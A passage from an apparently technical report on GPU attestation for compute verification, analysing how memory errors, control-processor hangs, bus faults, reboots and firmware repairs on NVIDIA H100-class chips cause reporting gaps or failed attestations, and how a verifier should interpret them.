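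NVIDIA's general guidance is closer to the first policy. *GPU Node Triage* recommends restarting the affected program and resetting the GPU at a convenient time. That entry is marked A100-only, but NVIDIA's *Error Containment* extends the principle to later generations, which it says do not need a reset after memory errors, except for rare uncontained ones.

In the current Xid catalogue, the recommended action depends on the other codes in the log. NVIDIA tells operators to look first for a rule that matches the combination of codes, and to use the entry for the single code only if no rule matches. Some rules and entries refer operators to the action reported in Xid 154. An operator who sees Xid 94 alone may therefore get different instructions from one who sees it with other errors.

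*[H200] XID 94 "Contained"*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports that six of the eight GPUs in an H200 server logged an error in NVLink, the connection between GPUs, and then Xid 94 within the same second. The message included "RST: No, D-RST: No", which appears to mean that the GPUs needed neither an immediate reset nor a later one. The program hung and recovered after a restart, and the memory error counters stayed at zero. Xid 94 on its own is therefore weak evidence that a GPU has damaged HBM.

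The operator's reset policy mainly affects when the verifier sees a gap. A GPU that needs a row remapped has to reset eventually under either policy. An operator who resets immediately creates a short gap right after the fault, while one who waits may combine several pending repairs with a planned reboot and create no extra gap. A verifier should ask each operator for its reset policy in advance and judge later gaps against it.

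### Errors in on-chip memory

SRAM errors are harder to classify because SRAM serves many parts of the processor. Lenovo's *H100 GPU problems* shows how to read the H100's SRAM error counters, which count errors separately for locations such as the cache, the arithmetic units and the microcontrollers. An error in the arithmetic units may crash the training program without affecting attestation. An error in a microcontroller could stop the GPU from signing if that microcontroller handles attestation requests.

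The GPU can't remap rows in SRAM as it can in HBM. Instead, NVIDIA sets a limit on distinct uncorrectable errors in one part of the SRAM. The limit is four where the hardware can only detect errors and two where it can also correct single-bit errors. A GPU that exceeds the limit qualifies for replacement, again subject to the diagnostic tool. The gap is then as long as for a GPU with failed HBM.

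### A repaired chip that fails attestation

A type of memory repair on the H100 family has caused healthy chips to fail attestation. NVIDIA describes the repair in an advisory about certain Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. If a memory channel (one of the connections between the processor and its HBM) is faulty, the diagnostics run before a return can permanently disable it by blowing fuses on the chip. The GPU can then be used again, which avoids an unnecessary replacement.

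The GPU includes its fuses in the measurements for its attestation report, so the repair changes those measurements. NVIDIA lists five driver versions with which a repaired GPU may fail attestation: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. The error message reports a measurement mismatch, as it might if somebody had tampered with the chip. Versions 550.127.05 and later accept the repaired hardware. Since the verifier selects its reference values by driver version, the values for the older versions probably don't allow for a disabled channel.

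Suppose an operator returns a repaired GPU to service with one of the older drivers and updates the driver three days later. The GPU may stop reporting while the diagnostics run. It then sends 432 reports at ten-minute intervals, and all fail. The other seven GPUs on the server use the same driver and pass. When the operator installs the new driver, all eight may briefly stop reporting, but they all pass afterwards.

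The verifier should record those 432 reports as failed attestations, not as gaps. Each arrived on time with a valid signature and the right nonce, so it proves that this particular chip had power and could sign. Treating it as missing would discard that evidence. But the verifier shouldn't mark the reports as passed just because the operator cites the advisory, since an operator who had loaded altered firmware could cite it too.

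A pass after the driver update doesn't prove that the repair caused the earlier failures either, because the GPU may have reset before the update and loaded different firmware. The verifier should keep the original reports and compare each measurement with the later one. If the repair is the cause, the firmware measurements in the failed reports should match NVIDIA's reference values for the old driver. Only the measurements that depend on the fuses should differ from the reference values, and they should presumably be the same in the report that passes. NVIDIA's advisory doesn't identify which measurements the repair changes, so the verifier would have to ask NVIDIA, and could also ask it to confirm that the chip had been repaired. The verifier can then add the explanation to the record while leaving the original result as a failure.

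A similar problem could arise on newer chips. NVIDIA's *RAS Repair* describes how some Blackwell GPUs can replace a failing memory channel with a spare while in service. After two remappings in the same bank, the next uncorrectable error there triggers the repair if a spare is available. The driver logs Xid 160, and the repair takes effect at the next reboot. The document doesn't mention attestation. If the repair changes the chip's measurements, a GPU could start failing attestation after an ordinary reboot, so a verifier should find out how NVIDIA's reference values handle the repair before relying on reports from these chips.

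## Control-processor faults and GPU resets

A GPU probably can't sign attestations if its control processor hangs, even when its memory and arithmetic units are intact. A GPU with a memory error can usually still sign them.

A GPU's control processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), starts up the GPU and manages its resources. The driver would otherwise do this work on the server's main processor. Meta attributed 17 of its Llama 3 interruptions to the GSP. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of 1,168 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer, ranks the GSP as the GPU's most vulnerable hardware component because it lacks robust error detection and recovery.

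The driver sends requests to the GSP and waits for the answers. It logs Xid 119 if an answer takes too long and Xid 120 if the software running on the GSP fails. One fault can produce both codes, and neither identifies the cause. NVIDIA lists seven types of cause, including faulty hardware, driver errors and overheating, and marks six of them for each code.

### Which processor signs the report

The driver only relays the report. The H100 has three small processors that could plausibly sign it: the GSP, SEC2, and the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which checks the GSP's firmware before it runs. The evidence favours the GSP.

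The most specific account comes from the NVIDIA engineer who named the GSP in the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing*. One partition of the GSP handles SPDM messages and another signs them. SPDM is a standard protocol that devices use to prove their identity and report measurements.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, still follows NVIDIA's patents in attributing the signing to SEC2, and identifies the FSP as the unit named in the NVIDIA talk. But its analysis of the certificates points to the GSP. The chip's identity certificate corresponds to start-up code built permanently into the GSP, and the chip derives its attestation key from measurements of firmware that includes the GSP's. Patents also cover many designs a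 company might build, so an engineer's answer about the H100 itself is probably better evidence than a patent.

Blackwell GPUs may work differently. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on these chips, and they suspect that NVIDIA is moving security functions to SEC2. If signing has moved too, SEC2 might keep working when the GSP hangs, but the driver might be unable to reach it.

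### Whether a hung GSP stops the reports

An attestation request should go unanswered during an Xid 119 or 120 error, leaving a gap in the attestations, because it takes the same route as the requests that time out. This is an inference, since NVIDIA's entry on these errors doesn't mention attestation.

Some GSP errors may cause no gap. The GSP might answer one request late and then recover, and NVIDIA says a reset or power cycle may be needed only if the error persists. The signing partition might keep working when another partition fails. These cases are probably rare, since *Story of Two GPUs* reports that more than 99% of GSP errors on Delta put the GPU in an error state and caused jobs to fail.

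A GPU with a hung GSP may still be computing. Gu and colleagues found that programs submit their computing work through other engines, so in principle the GPU could finish work it had already received even though it couldn't report. The failed jobs on Delta suggest that this wouldn't last long, but a verifier still shouldn't treat a GSP fault as proof that the chip stopped computing when its reports stopped.

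A hung GSP should cause a gap under all three reference designs, because each needs the GPU to sign. Even when the GSP works normally, Design B may be impossible on current GPUs in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. Nertney writes that the H100 in this mode limits the management controller to "an anonymous 'card health' only level of detail", and a verifier can't use an anonymous answer to identify a chip.

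### A reset in confidential mode

In confidential mode, the driver runs inside a protected virtual machine and encrypts its traffic with the GPU. A reset destroys the keys for that traffic, so the driver has to set up a new secure session afterwards. Nertney's white paper and the analysis by Gu and colleagues together give roughly this sequence:

1. The operator stops the programs that are using the GPU. The driver may log Xid 45 for programs that end this way.
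2. The GPU resets and loses its session keys. It blocks access to its memory until its firmware has scrubbed it, and the firmware also clears the registers and on-chip memory.
3. The driver supplies the GSP's firmware again. The FSP checks NVIDIA's signature on the first stage, which then loads and checks the rest.
4. The chip derives its attestation key again, and gets the same key as before if its firmware hasn't changed.
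5. The driver and the GSP negotiate a new shared secret and derive the session keys from it. An H100 has 44 of them.
6. The verifier sends a nonce, and the chip returns a signed report.
7. The user marks the GPU as ready, and it starts accepting work.

The gap ends at step 6, before the GPU can resume training. The ready setting doesn't require the operator to attest. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that programs can run only after a successful attestation, but according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), users can also set the ready bit manually.

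A new driver usually includes new GSP firmware, so updating the driver during the outage may also change the attestation key. Because the identity key in the fuses stays the same, the verifier should use the identity certificate to recognise a returning chip. Otherwise, it could mistake a repaired chip for a replacement.

A short reset may not show up in the reports. Gu and colleagues do not list a reset count among a report's contents. If a chip resets between two reports and returns with the same firmware, they might differ only in their nonces and signatures. A verifier concerned about firmware swaps would want the chip to include a reset counter in each report.

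Step 3 also limits designs B and C. On an H100, the GSP can't restart until the driver supplies its firmware. If a GPU resets while the server's operating system is down, it probably can't sign anything until the driver is back, even if the GPU has power and the management controller works. To avoid this, NVIDIA would have to store the necessary firmware on the GPU board.

A reset can also cause failed attestations, because it applies any mode change the operator has stored on the GPU board. According to NVIDIA's release notes, a GPU fails attestation when it is in the mode that lets developers use debugging tools. If an operator had selected that mode by mistake weeks earlier, a reset after an unrelated GSP fault could activate it. The GPU would keep the same identity and still send reports, but they would fail verification.

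### Why unloading the driver forces a reset

In confidential mode, the driver can't simply restart a GPU that it shut down when the last program exited, because the shutdown destroys the secret that the driver and the GPU share. *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2024) explains that the GPU won't negotiate a new secret until a function-level reset (a reset of that device alone) has scrubbed the GPU. Without the reset, a new session might read data left over from the previous one.

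Persistence mode, in which a background program keeps the GPU in use between jobs, avoids the reset. The deployment guide tells administrators to check this setting because the system may start the background program with persistence mode off.

A software crash normally causes no gap in reports, but with persistence mode off, it could interrupt the reports from every chip in a job. Suppose a confidential training job crashes on 2,000 servers. As its programs exit, the drivers shut down all 16,000 GPUs, and each needs a reset before it can report again. The verifier would lose reports from all of them at once, much as in a power failure.

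The reporting program could also cause this problem. If it opens the GPU for each report and then exits, an idle GPU will deliver one report, shut down and need a reset before the next. Keeping the GPU open between reports should prevent the shutdown.

### How long the gap lasts

The gap lasts as long as it takes to detect the fault, reset the GPU and obtain a new report. If monitoring software detects Xid 119 within a minute, the reset and driver start-up take two minutes, and attestation takes one more, the gap is at most four minutes. With these assumed times, a chip that must report every ten minutes would miss at most one report.

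Slow detection could make the gap much longer. If an operator relied on a 30-minute communication timeout, like ByteDance's, instead of watching for Xid codes, the chip would send no reports for about 33 minutes. The verifier would probably notice the missing reports before the operator noticed the fault.

An operator who collects evidence before resetting a GPU could also have an honest reason for a long gap in attestations. For suspected driver problems, NVIDIA asks operators to submit the output of its bug-report tool. The tool usually runs quickly, but NVIDIA tells operators to allow up to an hour.

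The longest documented case in this category is a GSP error on Delta, where recovery took 23 hours from when staff began draining the server to the end of the reboot. Unlike a GPU with a memory error, the affected GPU probably couldn't report while the server drained, because its GSP had stalled. The other GPUs on the server could have kept reporting until the reboot. As with memory errors, the operator of a large training job should recover much faster.

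| Case | Silence of the affected chip | Missed reports at ten-minute intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic detection and reset (assumed times) | 4 minutes | none or one |
| Detection by a 30-minute timer | about 33 minutes | three or four |
| Bug report collected before the reset | up to about 64 minutes | up to seven |
| Server drained and rebooted (*Story of Two GPUs*) | about 23 hours | about 138 |

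### When other GPUs lose their reports too

If the reset works and affects only one GPU, the verifier stops receiving reports from that chip for a few minutes, then receives them again under the same identity. NVIDIA's guidance for Xid 119 and 120 allows either a GPU reset or a power cycle of the whole server. *Story of Two GPUs*, however, states that a GSP error requires a reboot. Under design A, a reboot interrupts the reports from all the GPUs on the server.

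A reasonable operator would try the reset first and reboot if the GPU didn't come back. The driver has a separate code, Xid 143, for a GPU that fails to initialise. One chip would stop reporting, and seven more would stop some minutes later, when the machine reboots. If the error returns after a power cycle, NVIDIA recommends further debugging, and the original chip may still not be reporting long after the others have recovered.

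In confidential mode, even a successful reset of one GPU may interrupt all eight in its server. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the standard confidential mode allows only one GPU per virtual machine, which rules out direct communication between GPUs. A large H100 training run would need the alternative, Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine. In that mode, users have to shut down and relaunch the virtual machine to create new session keys. Since a reset destroys one GPU's keys, recovering that GPU would presumably interrupt the other seven.

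### Ordinary mode

In ordinary mode, the driver has no secure session to rebuild, and the user doesn't have to mark the GPU as ready. The driver can shut the GPU down and start it again without a reset. A hung GSP still requires a reset, and the driver must reload its firmware, so the gap for the affected chip should be only slightly shorter than in confidential mode. The bigger differences are that fewer events require a reset and that recovering one GPU doesn't require restarting a virtual machine with seven others.

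Large training runs probably use ordinary mode rather than confidential computing. Large clusters normally move data between servers with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly, and NVIDIA's release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing.

It isn't clear whether an H100 in ordinary mode would respond to an attestation request, because NVIDIA's white papers describe attestation as a step in setting up a confidential system. A verifier would need to settle this with NVIDIA before an agreement took effect. If the H100 can attest only in confidential mode, operators would have to run training under Protected PCIe, and the verifier should expect a typical GSP fault to interrupt eight attestation streams.

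## A GPU that falls off the bus

A GPU can lose its PCI Express (PCIe) connection, which links it to the server's main processor, while the rest of the server keeps running. According to NVIDIA, the driver logs Xid 79, "GPU has fallen off the bus", when it tries to access a GPU over PCIe and can't reach it. In-band attestation uses the same link, so the chip's reports should stop at once. Recovery usually requires a reboot, which interrupts the reports of every GPU on the server. This sequence is an inference from how attestation works and from accounts of the fault.

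The driver detects the fault only when it tries to use the GPU, so on an idle server, an attestation request could reveal it.

### Causes and frequency

NVIDIA lists failed PCIe hardware, faulty GPUs and driver problems as common causes of a GPU falling off the bus. *Story of Two GPUs* attributes the fault mostly to loose connections between the GPU and the motherboard, or to contacts that fail as the hardware repeatedly heats up and cools down.

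Dell's *PowerEdge* support note on the XE9680, an eight-GPU server, describes another cause. PCIe signals weaken as they cross the server, and small chips called retimers regenerate them. Signal faults around the retimers can make one or more GPUs disappear. The GPUs may return after an AC power cycle, which cuts all power to the server, but the next fault may affect different slots. If the slots change, the fault is probably in the server rather than in one GPU.

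Dell has released firmware to improve the signal on H100 and H200 servers. The firmware takes effect only after a power cycle, so installing it interrupts the reports of all eight GPUs, even on a server that has never lost a GPU. If the package also updates the GPUs' own firmware, their measurements will change.

Power problems can produce the same error. In *GPU has fallen off the bus (L40S)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes an eight-GPU server that keeps losing one or two GPUs, even at low temperature and utilisation. A reply suggests the cause could be loose connections, the power supply or a driver bug.

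The fault seems to be fairly rare. *Story of Two GPUs* counts ten Xid 79 errors on Delta's 448 A100s in 895 days, or about one per 960,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have one every two and a half days. The true rate may be higher, because Delta's A100 servers also locked up 27 times, and the driver can fail to log an error before a lockup.

Delta's 608 H100s had no Xid 79 errors in 146 days. That is weak evidence that the H100 is more reliable than the A100, since the A100's rate would have produced only about two errors. Delta's H100s also share a module with the server's main processor, which leaves fewer connections to work loose than in an ordinary eight-GPU server. The 504-GPU B200 cluster had two Xid 79 errors.

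### Whether the chip can still report

Under design A, the affected chip can't deliver a report because the driver's requests no longer reach it. In the L40S user's log, the driver repeatedly tried to send non-attestation requests to the GPU in the same second that it logged Xid 79, and each attempt failed with an error indicating that the GPU was lost. An attestation request also has to pass from the driver to the GPU, so it would probably fail immediately, whereas a request to a hung GSP has to time out.

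The other seven GPUs should keep reporting, even if the driver logs errors for them too. NVIDIA warns that when a GPU fails, the GPUs connected to it by NVLink may log Xid 74 because their link to it has gone down. Their own PCIe links still work, so an operator who cites Xid 74 errors to explain gaps in the other seven GPUs' reports would need to show that something else went wrong.

Under designs B and C, the result depends on what broke:

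| What broke | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe link or retimer | gap | possibly none | possibly none, with reports arriving after the reboot |
| Driver | gap | possibly none | possibly none, with reports arriving after the reboot |
| Loose GPU | gap | gap if the management wiring or power also disconnects | gap if power also disconnects |
| Power to the GPU | gap | gap | permanent gap |
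| Signing parts of the GPU | gap | gap | permanent gap |

The entries without a gap depend on the assumption that losing the link doesn't reset the GPU. If it did reset an H100, the driver couldn't reach the GPU to reload its firmware.

*GPU has fallen off the bus (Xid 79)*, another forum post, gives a little evidence about the management controller. It describes one user's server with eight A100s, which stops responding, sometimes after an Xid 79 error, and then reboots. The GPUs are visible in the management console before the reboot, but afterwards one or more are missing from both the operating system and the management controller's inventory, sometimes along with other parts of the PCIe system.

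The post has no confirmed diagnosis. A GPU that appears on an inventory list may not be able to sign a report, and the controller may have been showing an old list. Still, if the account is accurate, an out-of-band path could keep working through the original fault and then fail when the server reboots.

### One chip, then the whole server

A verifier using design A would normally see one chip stop reporting, then the other seven stop when the operator reboots the server. Suppose the link fails at 14:00, the operator reboots at 14:40, and reports resume at 14:50. If each chip reports every ten minutes, the first chip misses five reports and the others miss one each, for a total of 12.

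A GPU reset would avoid the second stage, but it may not work. In the L40S log, the driver recommends a reset through Xid 154, but the user found that only a reboot brought the GPUs back, and only temporarily. In *4x RTX 3090 "GPU has fallen off the bus"*, a user with consumer cards reports that two reset methods failed and an ordinary shutdown hung, but a forced reboot restored the GPU. These are only two users, but resets plausibly failed for both because the reset command may have to reach the GPU over the link that has failed. *Story of Two GPUs* still lists a GPU reset as a possible remedy. NVIDIA's triage guide tells operators to drain the server and report the problem.

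A hung shutdown could make the second stage longer. The operating system may close the reporting program before the shutdown hangs, and all eight chips would then stop reporting well before the reboot starts.

If the reboot restores the GPU, all eight attestation streams resume with the same identities. Otherwise, seven resume and the first chip is still missing. The operator may then try a power cycle, which causes another eight-chip gap and turns off the management controller. Liu and colleagues describe Amazon's repair process, in which servers with GPU errors go through increasingly invasive steps, with a health check after each. A single bad connection could therefore cause several eight-chip gaps in one day.

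The two stages can also happen at once. In an old support case from the software company Red Hat, a server crashed right after a GPU fell off the bus. All the chips on such a server would stop reporting together. Under design B, the first stage may not appear, but a reboot would still interrupt all eight streams.

An operator can also postpone the second stage. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huawei keeps a model available to users after one chip fails. The system excludes the chip and resumes service in about ten seconds, and the failed chip may never rejoin. A lost GPU left like this for a week would miss 1,008 reports, while its neighbours would miss none. An immediate reboot might have caused about a dozen missed reports. Postponement is less likely in a large training run, where the operator would replace the whole server with a spare and could reboot the failed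 server straight away.

### Reboot and repair times

The reboot itself can be quick. *Story of Two GPUs* includes the log of an H100 server that rebooted in under two minutes after a memory error. But GPU errors of all kinds made Delta's servers unavailable for an average of 0.88 hours (A100) or 2.2 hours (H100), mostly for draining and rebooting. Cui and colleagues say servers can be unavailable for up to 48 hours, including maintenance.

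Hardware repairs take longer. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, says that repairing or replacing a failed server typically takes hours or days. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips of an unnamed new type, where repairs often took several days, mainly because of the outside servicing schedule for the chips.

Finding the faulty part also causes delay. *HardwareDx* (2026), which describes a system for choosing repairs in cloud data centres, notes that each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. If one repair doesn't work, a technician tries another, and the tests that check a machine take many hours. A GPU that falls off the bus would probably need this kind of search, since the fault could be in the GPU, its connector, a retimer or the power supply.

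| Step | Published time | Which chips can report |
|---|---|---|
| Reboot of one H100 server (*Story of Two GPUs*) | under 2 minutes | none |
| Draining and reboot, average for all GPU errors (*Story of Two GPUs*) | 0.88 hours (A100), 2.2 hours (H100) | healthy chips, until the reboot |
| Draining, maintenance and reboot (Cui and colleagues) | up to 48 hours | healthy chips, while the server is on |
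| NVIDIA's long diagnostic test | about 30 minutes | healthy chips |
| Hardware repair (*SIGMA*) | often several days | none while the server is off |

No operator appears to have published how long it takes to replace a GPU, or a separate figure for a power cycle. *SIGMA* reports that automation cut the average "node recycling time" from 55.5 hours in March 2025 to 5.0 hours in August, but those times cover only fault detection and testing, and assume that a replacement server is available immediately. The paper's introduction gives a different improvement, from 116 hours to 12.

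Repair time largely determines how many chips are missing at any moment. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 2–5% of servers have a hardware failure each month. In a cluster of 2,048 servers, that would be 41 to 102 failures a month. If each failure left a server switched off for three days, four to ten servers would be off at any time, and 33 to 82 chips would be missing. If repairs took five hours, usually no more than one server would be off. A verifier could ask the operator for its average repair time and check whether the number of missing chips is consistent with it.

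### Servers held out of service

An operator can keep a suspect server out of large jobs without switching it off. The operator of the 504-GPU cluster ran jobs on 60 of its 63 servers, leaving three spares. *From Detection to Recovery* examines 224 multi-server sessions over 73 days and finds that three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. One of those three ran single-server jobs the whole time it was excluded from 60-server jobs. Three other frequently excluded servers did so for at least 92% of the time they were excluded.

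The operators had assigned those small jobs to keep suspect servers out of the large ones. They were worried about slow training rather than Xid 79, but they could do the same with a server that had lost a GPU and recovered it. Its eight chips would have power and a working driver, so the verifier would see no gap in their reports. A claim that a server was "out of service" therefore explains missing reports only if the server was also off or the operator had removed the reporting software.

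Keeping such a server out of large jobs makes sense because the fault tends to come back. The L40S user's GPUs disappeared again after each reboot, and *Story of Two GPUs* reports that Xid 79 errors nearly always lead to more Xid 79 errors in quick succession. Reflection AI, an AI developer, has a two-strike rule for servers that fail repeatedly, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It also runs an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours before a repaired server returns to work. The GPUs' reports could resume during this test.

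Repeated gaps can help locate the fault. If the same identity keeps disappearing, the GPU or its connection is the likely cause. If different chips on one server disappear at different times, as in Dell's note, a shared part is the more likely cause. If a technician moves the GPU to another server and its gaps continue there, the GPU itself is probably faulty.

### When the chip never comes back

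Some lost GPUs need replacing. NVIDIA usually requires its field diagnostic, which is more thorough than the 30-minute test, before it accepts a return. On Delta, staff replaced four A100s in 895 days because they failed to boot, and two H100s in 146 days because of memory faults. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would need a replacement about every six days at the A100 rate, or about every three days at the H100 rate. With so few cases, either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

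To connect a replacement's new attestation stream with the old chip's, the verifier needs records from before the failure. The driver's log contains a permanent identifier for each GPU and, in the L40S case, the board's serial number. It also contains a PCIe address, but that only identifies a position in the server, which the new GPU may occupy. If the verifier has already matched each chip's identity certificate to its serial number, it can check the operator's claim about which chip failed.

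A broken GPU can't attest to its own failure, so an operator could remove a working one, install it in a secret data centre and report an Xid 79 error. The attestation record would look the same as after a real failure: one chip disappears, and the server goes down for a while, then returns with seven old identities and one new one. The verifier would have to inspect the removed GPU or ask the manufacturer to confirm receiving it. The verifier should also keep the old identity on file in case the chip reappears.

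In a cloud data centre, a routine repair can change eight GPU identities at once. In *SIGMA*, the cloud provider moves the customer's virtual machine to a healthy server while it repairs the faulty one. To the customer, the server seems to return within hours, but with eight different GPUs. Seven of the old ones may be healthy, and they could reappear days later in another customer's virtual machine. A verifier that tracked only the first customer would see eight chips disappear and eight unfamiliar ones replace them. To follow the chips through a repair, it would need a register of every GPU at the site, including the spares.

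## Server crashes, reboots and maintenance

When a server crashes or reboots, a verifier using design A would normally see all eight of the server's attestation streams stop within one reporting interval and later resume within another. Designs B and C might record much less, depending on whether the GPUs lost power or reset. These are inferences from server documentation and published recovery times.

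### What stays on in each event

When a server's operating system crashes, the GPUs keep their power and loaded firmware, and the management controller (BMC) keeps running. OpenMetal, a hosting company, tells customers that they can still reach a server's management interface when its operating system is unhealthy. Under design B the GPUs could therefore keep reporting, and under design C they could keep signing and storing reports. Linux normally stays frozen after a serious crash unless an administrator has set it to restart, so a server can remain in this state until somebody notices.

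A warm reboot restarts the operating system without cutting the power. The BMC keeps running, but the reboot normally resets the GPUs. Designs B and C would therefore probably have a gap too, until the driver reloads the GPUs' firmware.

A full power cycle can be DC or AC. In a DC power cycle, the BMC stays on standby power while it turns the server's main power off and on again. The GPUs are off until main power returns, so the BMC has no attestations from them to pass on. Dell says its management controller omits the H100 board from its inventory by design while the server is off. An AC power cycle also cuts power to the BMC.

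| Event | GPU power | BMC | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, until the reboot | on | runs | gap for all eight | possibly none | none, reports arrive late |
| Warm reboot | on | runs | gap for all eight | gap until the driver loads | permanent gap until the driver loads |
| DC power cycle | off, then on | runs | gap for all eight | gap for all eight | permanent gap |
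| AC power cycle | off, then on | off, then on | gap for all eight | gap for all eight | permanent gap |
| Firmware update | on, then usually a power cycle | restarts if updated | gap, often from the start of the update | gap at the restarts, possibly longer | permanent gap at the restarts, possibly longer |

A reboot labeled "warm" may still cut power to the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence*, written for racks of tightly connected servers, defines a warm reboot as one that never loses power. But the procedure shuts down every server in the rack and then turns each one on again through its BMC. This presumably cuts power to the GPUs, even though the rack stays powered. A verifier should find out whether the GPUs lost power rather than rely on the label in the operator's log.

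### How long a reboot gap lasts

Under design A, the gap lasts from when the operating system stops responding until the verifier accepts a new report. Its length is the total time taken to detect the crash, shut down, boot, load the driver, set up a secure session if the GPU is in confidential mode, and produce a report.

Detection matters only for crashes, where it can take longer than the reboot. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's inspections detect a fault in the operating system's kernel (its core) within two seconds. Without them, the training job would wait for a communication timeout, about ten minutes by default in PyTorch, the library ByteDance uses.

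No operator appears to have published a boot time for an eight-GPU server, either in total or for each of these stages. The nearest figures come from the Delta supercomputer, where one H100 server rebooted in under two minutes. *Story of Two GPUs* also estimates that a failed server there takes 0.3 hours (18 minutes) to service. That is well below the paper's averages for GPU errors, so the estimates probably measure different things.

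Reboots of other large machines can take much longer. Selwood timed shutdown, boot and post-boot set-up separately on Cray supercomputers in *Rev Up Compute Node Reboots*. Engineers cut the average reboot time from 35.5 minutes to 10.4 by moving installation work out of the reboot and starting services in parallel. The same model of server could therefore stop sending attestations for three times as long at one site as at another, even when both are working normally.

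A warm reboot can be faster than a power cycle because the server doesn't have to retune its connection to its memory chips. HPE's *Enabling or disabling Memory Fast Training* describes a setting that reuses the tuning values saved at the last cold boot.

Loading the GPU driver can add about a minute to the interruption. In *Only 4/8 GPUs can be initialized with AMD SEV-SNP*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user's log shows NVIDIA's driver loading about 51 seconds after the kernel started. If the GPUs serve virtual machines, the administrator also has to reassign them after each reboot of the physical server, as Nertney explains in the deployment guide. A script can do this in seconds, but without one, healthy GPUs in a running server could produce no attestations until somebody logs in and reassigns them.

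The examples below combine these published times with an assumed two minutes for loading the driver, setting up the session and producing the first report. Reports are due every ten minutes.

| Example | Length of outage | Missed reports per chip | Average for eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash detected in 2 seconds, 2-minute reboot | about 4 minutes | none or one | 3.2 |
| 10-minute timeout, 10.4-minute reboot | about 22 minutes | two or three | 18 |
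| 10-minute timeout, 35.5-minute reboot | about 48 minutes | four or five | 38 |
| Planned reboot that takes four hours | 4 hours | 24 | 192 |

Cloudflare's *How we reduced core unit boot time from hours to minutes* (2026) describes an extreme case in which core servers took four hours to reboot after firmware updates, until engineers removed some unnecessary timeouts. They were not GPU servers, but a similar boot problem could affect any server.

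Normal boot times also change. In July 2026, Google Cloud warned in its *release notes* that a kernel migration and security updates might make some confidential virtual machines boot more slowly from August. It said the slowdown should end by November. A verifier who flags any reboot that takes longer than an operator's usual time would need to update that limit.

Reboots may be a small part of everyday software trouble. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues counted 5,762 program restarts in NVIDIA's Dynamo cluster, and none followed a server reboot. However, they counted only programs that restarted in place, so they could have missed programs that moved to another server.

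### When only some of the GPUs return

All eight GPUs normally return within a few minutes of each other, but a reboot can expose a second fault. The user in the forum thread could initialise only four of the eight GPUs in a confidential virtual machine. With design A, a verifier would see eight streams stop and only four resume, even though the other four GPUs might have power and working signing parts.

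Power cycles carry a similar risk. NVIDIA warns that version 1.6.0 of its firmware for eight-GPU Hopper boards made GPUs more likely to fall off the PCIe bus during a DC power cycle. Another reboot brings them back, and version 1.7.0 fixed the problem. On a server running version 1.6.0, a planned power cycle could leave one GPU's attestation stream missing, and the reboot to restore it would interrupt the other seven again.

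The pattern also depends on how the operator divides the server. NVIDIA's confidential mode can run several virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. If one virtual machine crashes, only its GPU stops sending attestations. A crash of the physical server stops attestations from all of the GPUs, but they may resume one by one as the virtual machines start.

Software inside a virtual machine can also prevent a healthy GPU from sending attestations. In May 2026, Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* listed a known issue in which a confidential program with an H100 could stop with a GPU driver installation error. Without a driver, the GPU can't send attestations in-band, even though the server has booted normally.

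### The measurement-9 case

A short gap in attestations can become a long run of failures if a GPU comes back from a reboot with an unexpected measurement. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, a post on a public issue tracker, Google Cloud customer lripoll96 described this happening on a confidential virtual machine with one H100. After reboots started by either the customer or Google, the GPU failed attestation because its measurement at index 9 didn't match NVIDIA's reference value. Only fully stopping and starting the virtual machine fixed the mismatch, and it returned after later reboots.

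No public reply from NVIDIA to the customer's report has turned up, but Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists the same mismatch as a known issue that Google and NVIDIA are working to fix. Google gives the same workaround and confirms that rebooting from inside the virtual machine doesn't help. The problem therefore isn't limited to one customer, although Google doesn't give its frequency or cause.

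NVIDIA's reference files give the measurements generic names, so an outsider can't tell from the index number which component differed. One plausible explanation is that a stop and start resets something on the GPU that a guest reboot does not. If so, an operator who runs training directly on physical servers might see the same problem after a warm reboot but not after a power cycle. There is no public evidence either way.

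Suppose a GPU with this problem reboots from 13:58 to 14:02 and misses the report due at 14:00. It then reports every ten minutes, and each report fails until the operator stops the virtual machine at 09:05 the next morning. The verifier records one missing report and 114 failed ones. If the operator left the virtual machine running for a week, the reboot could lead to about a thousand failed reports.

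The verifier should count these reports as failures rather than gaps, as with the H100 memory repair that changes a chip's fuses. NVIDIA's attestation results list the nonce check and the measurement check separately, so a report can fail on measurement 9 while its nonce still matches.

The workaround makes the case harder to resolve. A stopped virtual machine releases its physical GPU, and Google may restart it with a different one. If the new report passes but carries a different identity certificate, it proves nothing about the chip that failed. The verifier would have to find the old chip and get a report from it.

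Even if the same chip later passed, its firmware could have been altered in the meantime. A verifier could test the innocent explanation by asking the operator to reboot a few similar GPUs at a time the verifier chooses. If the known issue caused the mismatch, some of those GPUs should show the same mismatch at index 9 and nowhere else. The verifier could also set a deadline for the full restart. A six-hour limit would allow at most 36 failed reports per chip.

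### What happens during a firmware update

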